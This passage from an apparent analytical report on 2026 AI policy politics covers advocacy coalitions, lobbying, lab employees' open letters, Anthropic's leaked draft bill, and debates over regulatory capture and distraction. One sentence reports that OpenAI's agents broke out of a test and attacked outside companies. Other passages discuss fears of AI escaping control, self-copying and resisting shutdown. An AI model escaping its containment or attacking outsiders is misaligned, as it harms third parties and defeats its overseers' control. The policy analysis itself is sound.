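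Michael Toscano, the network's other leader, works at the Institute for Family Studies. One of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 grants is for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that studies marriage, child well-being and technology in family life. That description closely fits Toscano's employer, so religious and secular campaigners were probably working together here too.

In 2026, Catholics pressed Congress more openly. On 2 June, the Jesuits of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about what the encyclical meant for AI policy (Desciak, *Jesuits to Congress*, 2026). In August, Leo asked Catholic legislators to establish oversight of AI (Arocho Esteves, *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily life*, 2026). The same month, Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley endorsed the encyclical (McLellan, *Bill Gates and Silicon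 Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, 2026), though a politician risks very little by doing so. Trump was still pushing for rapid development of AI and data centres in October (Scanlon, *Washington Letter*, 2026).

Religious influence on a legislative text is clearest in Hawley's 2025 bill to protect children from AI companions. Chow reports that a policy working group assembled by Faith Family Technology shaped the bill's final wording, but does not include an account from Hawley's office of how much the wording changed. The bill addresses chatbots that befriend or seduce teenagers. These chatbots have already harmed teenagers, and pastors hear about it from parents.

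## The coalitions that press for limits and those that resist

The faith leaders who wrote to Congress about state AI laws were on the same side as trade unions, secular campaigners and politicians from both parties, who mostly disagree with them on other issues. Coalitions like this can last for decades or break up the first time a bill is amended, depending largely on why each member joined.

### Coalitions, expert networks and alliances of convenience

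Paul Sabatier, an American political scientist, developed the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s to explain policy disputes that last many years. An advocacy coalition can include legislators, officials, researchers, journalists and campaigners. Its members share core beliefs about an issue, pool their money, information and contacts, and coordinate for a decade or more. Sabatier sorted beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs concern basic values, and people almost never change them. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field, and cover how serious the problem is, what causes it and who should have the power to deal with it. Secondary beliefs concern details such as the size of a fine. Members will give up secondary beliefs to protect the policy core, so a coalition can survive a lost vote or an unwelcome compromise.

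Another political scientist, Peter Haas, used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts whom officials trust because the experts understand something the officials do not. Such a network can influence policy without the backing of voters. It has the most influence when a government faces something new and confusing, and it loses that influence when officials stop consulting it.

Members of an alliance of convenience don't need shared beliefs or special knowledge. The economist Bruce Yandle's example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it because they objected to drink, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their competitors for a day. The alliance would have ended if someone had proposed arresting bootleggers. So one way to tell an alliance of convenience from a coalition is to check whether members leave when the proposal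 changes slightly.

### Who the groups are

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the American non-profit Higher Ground Institute, sorts the people fighting over American AI policy into six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The groups below mostly follow Gage's, but lab employees have their own group and the Pragmatists, who work on the wording of bills, do not.

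Safety researchers and their donors think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for frontier labs now. Much of their money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* says Open Philanthropy was at first very sceptical of AI safety and concentrated on global poverty. It changed its mind along with other leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Anthropic has become another large funder, with $40 million for Public First Action, which supports candidates in both parties. The coalition works through research, testing, fellowships and private briefings, and lately through elections.

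Lab employees know the technology best, but the companies they want to restrain pay their salaries. They sign letters, resign in public and give money, sometimes to groups that attack their own industry. The largest single donor to Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns to make AI money a political liability, was an OpenAI employee who gave $200,000, according to Gage's September edition, *The AI Factions*.

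Left populists think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. They treat job losses, surveillance and deepfakes as real harms and also as ways to recruit people to a larger fight over wealth and power. Many of them want to stop the construction of data centres, and some favour a "token tax" on AI use to make the labs negotiate. The American Federation of Teachers and the professors' association AAUP help fund Guardrails Alliance. But the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not brought the unions to a single position. The building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring, while actors and writers are fighting over consent and pay for training data.

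Right populists, of whom Steve Bannon is the best known, distrust big technology companies and worry about children, work and surveillance. Humans First, a self-described grassroots conservative organisation chaired by a veteran of the Tea Party movement, protests against data centres. Some conservative outlets have disowned it and accused it of being a front for the left, and a source told Axios that nobody in the group had any access to the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). Republicans who might agree with the populists have a practical reason to hold back, because openly turning against AI companies would, as Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs*, alienate the technology investors in Trump's alliance.

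Critics of present-day harms, Gage's AI Ethics faction, work mostly at universities and non-profits, where they study biased software, surveillance and the treatment of workers. They have influence but spend nothing on elections. Many of them resent the attention that extinction gets. Some argue that the fear of extinction and the rush to build superintelligence come from the same futurist ideologies, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. The dispute over that charge has caused resentment on both sides.

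Investors and firms opposed to regulation expect AI to bring abundance. They say that rules protect incumbents and help China, and they want a single federal law to override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to their main super PAC, Leading the Future, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. According to Leicht's *The Devil You Know*, the US president gave these investors and firms a large say over policies few voters cared about, in return for expertise, business connections and intellectual respectability. But unlike the Christian right, they bring few voters of their own, so their position weakens when the public starts to care about those policies.

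The coalitions also compete over reputation. After an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026 drew attention to the risk of extinction, a wave of online posts accused safety groups of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the attacks, though he granted that the safety groups were well funded too. Johnston runs a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, so he is not neutral. Sabatier and his colleagues observed long ago that opponents in such disputes tend to overestimate each other's power and wickedness.

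### Where the sorting is debatable

Gage's map is a good guide to American money and slogans, and is particularly useful for showing how different groups use the same words. "Safety" can mean preventing extinction, bias or harm to children, depending on the speaker, and investors take it as cover for regulatory capture. One group uses "accountability" to mean testing models, while another uses it to mean antitrust cases. Two politicians who both promise AI safety may therefore mean entirely different things.

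A person can easily belong to several of these factions, because Gage defines the AI Populists by what they think about power, most of the others by what they think AI is, and the Pragmatists by the kind of work they do. Companies are even harder to place. OpenAI's president is a main funder of the Tech Right, while hundreds of its employees have asked for the means to slow AI down. Gage places Anthropic's money on the AI Safety side, although many safety advocates now regard the company as their chief opponent.

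Other writers count fewer factions than Gage's six. Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* tells its three apart by vocabulary. *AI discourse analyzed*, which used an AI model to group about 740 accounts by their tweets, has five, including one for people who want open-source AI, who have no separate group in Gage's list. That omission matters because open models divide the industry. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, got Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to sign a letter against restricting open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On that question, two labs that want government to regulate frontier AI sided with companies that mostly don't.

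### Experts and donors in London and Washington

The British government quickly came to rely on AI safety specialists in 2023. Ministers chose Ian Hogarth to chair the Foundation Model Taskforce two months after he published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging people to slow the race to "God-like AI". His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI aligned with human aims, but also the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. That September, Laurie Clarke reported in Politico's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* that people with ties to effective altruism had gained unusual influence over the prime minister's policy.

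A month later, Brendan Bordelon described an American version in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, also for Politico. The Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer legislators towards focusing on distant catastrophes and adopting rules that suited the leading labs. Horizon replied that it took no policy positions and that the host offices directed the fellows' work. Outside funding for congressional expertise was normal, and in December 2023 Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association.

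The donors clearly paid for access, but whether their money changed policy is much less certain. Britain's case fits Haas's account well, because ministers faced a new problem and needed people who could test frontier models, and few such people worked outside the labs and this network. A fellow in Washington is in a weaker position, assisting an elected member who has voters and donors to please. Three years after Bordelon's report, Congress was still discussing drafts of a frontier AI law. In Britain, the specialists kept their institute when the government changed, but they could not stop ministers from renaming it and redirecting its public message.

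ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, chose to lobby openly. Its staff approach legislators one at a time, whether or not they have shown an interest, and tell them plainly that AI could cause human extinction. They then ask them to sign a public statement that recognises the risk and supports binding rules on the most powerful systems. Leticia García, one of the group's policy advisers, wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than seventy British parliamentarians in about six months and that very few were up to date on the subject. By December 2025, more than a hundred parliamentarians had signed the statement.

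The method produces remarks by individual politicians, which is the lowest level of uptake, but it has an advantage over placing experts. A politician who has signed in public faces a small political penalty for changing sides, whereas a minister can drop an adviser without anybody noticing. However, backbenchers do not write government policy, and signing a general statement does not commit them to any particular clause.

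### From Steve Bannon to Susan Rice

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, drew endorsements from both Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Other individual signatories included the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a long-standing critic of the technology industry. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and Humans First were among the organisations that signed, but no frontier lab did.

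Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute helped to coordinate the project, according to the newspaper Dawn. The institute had already organised a shorter statement in October 2025 supporting a ban on superintelligence, which Bannon signed along with Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In the month of the declaration, the institute launched a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for AI regulation, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with it on harm from AI companions. Both appear in the announcements beside the institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*.

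The signers set out some thirty principles under five themes. Catastrophic risk is mostly in the first, on keeping humans in charge. They want to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". They also oppose any AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. The other themes cover monopolies, childhood, family, privacy, liability and the signers' opposition to legal personhood for machines. People who care mainly about children or wages signed on to the prohibition, which goes further than what the faith leaders requested in their letter to Congress four months earlier.

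The longer a list of principles is, the easier it is for each signer to care about only a few of them. The signers also left out the questions that divide them. They called for independent oversight with "genuine authority" to prohibit a system, which in practice means a strong regulator, though Bannon said in 2017 that he wanted the "deconstruction of the administrative state". They did not say which agency should have the power, whether states could go further than the federal government, or what should happen if China declined to stop. When Project Liberty Institute endorsed the text, it acknowledged that the provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration" before they could become policy.

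The declaration is best seen as an alliance of convenience with a small advocacy coalition inside it. At least nineteen of its individual signers also signed the statement against Anthropic eight months later, including the leaders of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI US. They agree that nobody should be building superintelligence now, they have money and staff, and several have worked together for years. Most of the famous signers have contributed only their signatures, and it is unclear whether they will do more.

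### Lab employees ask for a brake

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a test and attacked outside companies. By that evening 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The count passed 1,200 within a day. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

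The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask anybody to slow down. They worried most about recursive self-improvement too fast for people to understand or control. A company that slows down alone falls behind less careful rivals, so they wanted someone outside the industry who could verify that everybody had slowed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause" but were concerned about where the technology was going.

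The modesty of the request matters a great deal. Hundreds of employees supported a brake, but few had signed the Future of Life Institute's earlier call for a prohibition. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six signatories at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. Nine months of alarming news may explain some of the difference, but the simplest explanation is that most people at the labs want to keep building. Signing the call for a brake was also fairly safe once employees' own bosses had approved. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees took a bigger risk earlier in the year, when they signed an open letter opposing the Pentagon's terms for military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating over those terms (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

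### Their bosses ask for rules

Company chiefs used to appear in AI policy mainly as people governments might regulate. In 2026 they began publicly demanding that the government act. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a mechanism for a coordinated global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

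On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Labs would at first voluntarily submit their models for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. Independent members would hold a majority on the board, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis told Axios that he had spent months briefing officials and rival labs before announcing the proposal (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

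Amodei preferred something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block releases from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog. It would certify countries and companies and withhold access to the best models from those that did not comply. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which compares the three plans, finds wide agreement on outside testing and on a single system of rules. The chiefs disagree about who should make the final decision. In Sabatier's terms, this disagreement belongs to the policy core, because choosing between a board that the industry funds and an agency that can overrule the industry means deciding who should hold power.

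Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang were among the chief executives who did not join in. They argued that the greater danger was a few companies and governments controlling AI, and that the remedy was to spread it widely. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes Altman as trying to support both sides, since OpenAI backed the open-weights letter while its researchers helped shape "Pacing the Frontier".

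The demands grew after the resignation in September. Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of other frontier labs joined him within days, according to *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argued that a law should require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside the labs, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, one of the main funders of the campaign to override state AI laws, proposed that labs, including their own, agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

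### Why the safety side split over Anthropic

For years, many safety advocates hoped that Anthropic would use its position as a leading AI developer to win strong rules in Washington. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The bill would also override some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

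Advocates were "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's leaked draft bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei had asked for an agency that could stop a release on its first day, but the draft specified when the agency could not stop one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that policymakers had asked the company to turn its June proposals into legal language, and that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*,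 found this worrying in itself, because a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. Anthropic promised to revise the text.

The argument soon widened to the company as a whole. Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate at the non-profit Encode, listed nine complaints, including huge purchases of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. In a long reply, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei admitted some mistakes and offered his own list of sacrifices the company had made: support for California's SB 53, strict biological safeguards, the delay of the Mythos model and the fight with the Pentagon. He said that Anthropic's strategy had always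 been a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for everyone, and that this works far better when that company is in the lead.

His list is hard to dismiss, since several items lost the company money or government goodwill, but it doesn't answer the main objection. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than your rivals. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that job has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Anthropic's compromises make sense as a way to gain influence if having a careful lab at the front makes the race safer, but if it makes the race faster, no amount of good safeguards makes up for taking part.

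On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that the company had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving rules. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," they concluded. Soares and Tegmark signed, and the Future of Life Institute backed them in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). People whose goals are opposite to Soares and Tegmark's also signed, including Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Émile Torres, a leading critic of the ideas behind the fear of extinction, also signed,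 as did the chairman of Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that Gage counts among the Tech Right's allies.

"People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. He meant this as a strength, and it is one for a criticism of one company's honesty. But it also means that this was never an advocacy coalition. The statement names no law, and its signers could not have agreed on one. A bill to restrict open-weight models, for instance, would quickly set Wolf and Verdon against many of the safety researchers. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than a thousand people had signed by 24 November. The share sale went ahead and raised over $81 billion, the largest sum in history, so the statement does not seem to have deterred investors.

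Gage describes Anthropic as the flashpoint within a single safety faction. Sabatier's layers of belief suggest that there were two groups all along. Both believe that AI could kill everyone, but one thinks a responsible company should build it and the other thinks nobody should. They disagree about the remedy and about who should have the power, and they can no longer ignore that disagreement once someone starts writing a law.

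### Which alliances survive a bill

The alliance against preemption has the best record. In the 2025 fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, the left-wing senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders sided with Bannon and the Republicans Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Marjorie Taylor Greene. They won the Senate vote easily in July and later beat an attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill. They could not stop the president from ordering a task force in December to sue states over their AI laws. The alliance lasted because its members only had to agree on blocking preemption. Hawley could oppose it to protect state laws on children, Warren to protect those on discrimination, and safety groups to protect SB 53.

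Local alliances against data centres have also held up, for much the same reason, though they are more about electricity bills and farmland than loss of control. They come under strain when someone has to write the terms. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year halt to new data centres, while State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who had wanted a three-year halt, toured Republican areas to build support for a stricter bill. Construction unions oppose any halt.

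Protecting children has the widest support of any cause, but even there the alliance disagrees about the remedy. Encode and the parents' group Fairplay want companies to have a legal duty of care and to check users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes age checks, which it regards as an identity checkpoint for the whole internet. The Center for Democracy and Technology, one of its allies on this issue, signed a letter with Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually opposes regulation.

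Rules for frontier models have the weakest alliance behind them. The labs agree on testing but not on who should be in charge. The obvious bargain is for Congress to give the labs one national rule in exchange for compulsory testing. Safety groups might accept that if the tests were strict enough, since they care mostly about a handful of companies. The populists would probably refuse, because they would have to give up state laws on chatbots, jobs and data centres for protection against a danger that is not their main concern. Anthropic's draft offered a version of this bargain, but even the safety advocates consider its tests too weak, and they want a stronger regulator.

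## Is the fear an industry strategy or a distraction?

Many opponents of rules for frontier models ask why anybody is talking about catastrophe, and say little about whether the rules would work. Some say that AI firms promote the fear to get rules that shut out their rivals. Others say that it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, or that somebody staged the alarm for political ends. Critics often combine these accusations, but each needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one without the others.

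### Do firms spread the fear to shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Applied to catastrophic risk, the accusation goes like this:

1. Leading AI firms warn governments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Governments that believe the warning write rules that burden small firms and makers of open models more than the leaders.
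3. The leading firms give the warning in order to get such rules.

Conclusion: the warning is a means of shutting out rivals.

Some leading firms do warn of catastrophe, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement about extinction. The best objection to calling this an industry strategy is that executives mostly tell legislators other things. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted short passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American firms are building a technology that carries American values. Catastrophe was not one of them. Richard Blumenthal,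 the subcommittee's chairman, believed that superhuman AI might be a couple of years away, but he thought a pause would not happen because a "gold rush" was under way. If the industry captured these hearings, it did so mainly by promising benefits and presenting AI as inevitable.

Leach describes the participants in her study as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her appendix classes only eight of the 21 purely as industry. Adding academics with company ties and former employees brings the count to 13, but that includes William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and become a critic. Her method shows what people said at the hearings, but not who persuaded whom. She sets a remark by Nvidia's chief scientist, that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", beside Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image, but Booker used it first, at the first hearing, and the scientist spoke at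 the third. She did not compare these hearings with others that had fewer industry witnesses, or trace any clause of a law back to the testimony. She also left out lobbying, so someone who suspects regulatory capture can still argue that firms may use the warning differently in private.

Legislators have written the rules in ways that weaken the claim that they hurt small firms most. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the senators that no new law should stop smaller companies, open-source models or small-scale research. But revenue thresholds do not protect everyone. If a rule requires developers to be able to shut down their models, a firm that runs them on its own servers can easily comply, while a firm that lets anybody download them would find it close to impossible. Anthropic, which sells access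 to closed models, declined to sign the July 2026 letter defending open ones. Whatever its reasons were, the worry about regulatory capture is reasonable here.

Motive is the hardest part to establish. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the fear serves the industry. He starts with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer unfavourable scientific findings by asking for more research. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks, whereas AI executives talk theirs up. He thinks they did so to make documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and to suggest that only the makers of these systems could control them. According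 to Kayser-Bril, none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023, including Elon Musk, kept to it. He adds that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023, he writes, Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the extinction warning, and moments later she praised voluntary rules that companies had designed.

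Kayser-Bril's evidence consists of timing and an analogy with tobacco. He produces no memo or witness, and he thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in secret. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because British ministers wrote about non-aligned AGI in September 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, and the Future of Life Institute, not a company, organised the moratorium letter. The tobacco analogy is also inconclusive, because a firm that sincerely believed its product might kill everyone would say so too.

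In his theory, firms talk about catastrophe to escape rules, whereas in the usual capture argument they do it to obtain them. Firms that wanted barriers against newcomers should welcome a demanding approval process, and firms that wanted to escape regulation should fight one.

Many in the AI industry have fought regulation. OpenAI's president is a main funder of the campaign against state AI laws. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the investor and podcaster who was President Trump's AI adviser in the first year of his second term, has endorsed a midterm operation of more than $100 million against candidates who favour tougher rules. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough for officials to consider reviewing frontier models before release. Trump weakened the 90-day plan after Sacks and industry leaders complained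 about the delay, although a compulsory three-month wait would have hindered small competitors most, since they can least afford to sit idle.

The reply is that "the industry" is not one actor. We can't learn why Anthropic funds candidates who want some rules by looking at money from investors who want none. Even for Anthropic alone, the evidence about motive is mixed. A firm can seek mild rules while fighting strict ones, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill fits well with the suspicion that Anthropic is doing this. But Amodei's November proposal of a compulsory wait doesn't fit that suspicion well, because the wait would hurt the leading labs most.

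Sacks makes the same charge from the opposite political side. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (Pinsker, 2026), a column for the conservative site PJ Media, mocked AI "oligarchs" who, it said, stand to gain from becoming a "government-protected, legally-insulated cartel". AlgorithmWatch wants strong rules for the systems that exist now, while Sacks wants very few rules at all. Someone who believes the charge could therefore as easily want a regulator independent of the labs as no regulator.

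Capture can also happen without rules, because a government that leaves firms alone on those firms' advice is serving them too. Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg.

### Does it draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument has supporters who have no quarrel with the labs' sincerity. It can be put this way:

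1. Talk of catastrophe takes up a large share of the attention and money that go to the problems of AI.
2. Attention and money are limited, so what goes to catastrophe is lost to present harms such as biased software, surveillance and fraud.
3. With that attention and money, governments would do more about present harms.

Conclusion: talk of catastrophe leaves people less protected from present harms.

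Müller and Spielkamp set out AlgorithmWatch's position more fully in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but object to the "outsized" attention that AGI and superintelligence receive. They note that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and that one of its fellows went to work in 2022 for Senator Martin Heinrich, who later led the Senate's AI forums with three other senators. They also explain why companies might be comfortable talking about extinction. Superintelligence that stays under control doesn't threaten profits, and nobody would be left to care about profits if it escaped control. By contrast, a rule against discrimination in hiring software costs companies money this year.

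Most official discussion of AI has been about matters other than catastrophe, which counts against the claim that fear of catastrophe draws attention away from other problems. Two of the six Senate hearings that Leach studied were about journalism and election deepfakes, and African governments have barely mentioned misaligned AI in their strategies. Supporters of the claim can answer that catastrophe still dominates in some places, such as the Bletchley summit or the grants of a few large donors. But those donors might otherwise have spent their money on global poverty rather than on other AI problems.

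*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then measured what worried them. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which stayed the greater worry throughout.

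This is good evidence against one version of the argument, in which frightened members of the public forget about bias and privacy. But people can worry about extinction and deepfakes at once, whereas a committee with limited time has to choose between them. Baumgartner and Jones's work on agendas gives reason to think legislative time is scarce, and the experiments did not test how legislatures use it. Reading some headlines is also much less exposure than three years of news. A proper test of the effect on legislatures, which Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to run, would track hearing hours, staff and bills on both kinds of harm before and after attention to catastrophe rose.

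*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is a philosophical paper that reconstructs the distraction argument from opinion pieces and interviews. In this reconstruction, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, lets companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write proposals about AI that does not exist yet. A further premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from real harm.

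The paper argues that the causal claims are weak. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the paper argues that ChatGPT explains the boom better, and that the boom then increased the fear. Even if the fear did attract investment, some of that money could go to present problems. The paper concedes that executives are prominent in the debate, but many academics and politicians without the same financial interest signed the same warnings. One of its seven contributors works at the Future of Life Institute, but that is no reason to reject the reasoning, which anyone can check. A better objection is that Müller and Spielkamp's argument doesn't depend on the claim about investment, because it is about priorities inside foundations and governments.

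They trace those priorities to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Multiplying even a tiny chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live gives a figure that no present injustice can match. They object that the chance is a guess, because nobody has observed repeated trials, and that the calculation leaves out rights and dignity because they are hard to count. Both objections are fair, but the case for attention to catastrophe doesn't have to rely on future generations. If the chance that AI kills everyone were 1%, the expected loss among the roughly eight billion people now alive would be 80 million deaths. The dispute is then over whether the evidence supports a guess of 1%, and longtermism has no bearing on that.

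It is also hard to show that governments would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for years before ChatGPT. The EU was already writing the AI Act by then, and the final law covers both discrimination and systemic risk. Britain is closer to a case of displacement, since its AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025, but ministers gave national security, not extinction, as the reason.

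Concern about catastrophe could most plausibly weaken protection from present harms through a bargain like the one in Anthropic's draft bill, in which people could lose state protections from those harms in exchange for a federal rule about catastrophe. This could happen even if both concerns received enough attention.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, worry about a different loss, that governments will consider a narrower range of remedies. They compared one text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears extinction; Andreessen, who wants faster progress; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harm to marginalised groups. They conclude that the institute fearing extinction encourages central control, that Andreessen rejects regulation, and that some critics of present harms come close to regarding reform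 as futile. Three texts are too few to support claims about whole movements, but the comparison is still useful because it treats those who call the fear a distraction as having blind spots of their own.

### Was the alarm staged?

In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported. The argument behind the suggestion is roughly this:

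1. A well-funded network had the means and the motive to create a scare before the November elections.
2. That network arranged the resignation and the alarm that followed.
3. An arranged alarm is a political operation and not an honest response to danger.

Conclusion: the alarm was staged for political ends.

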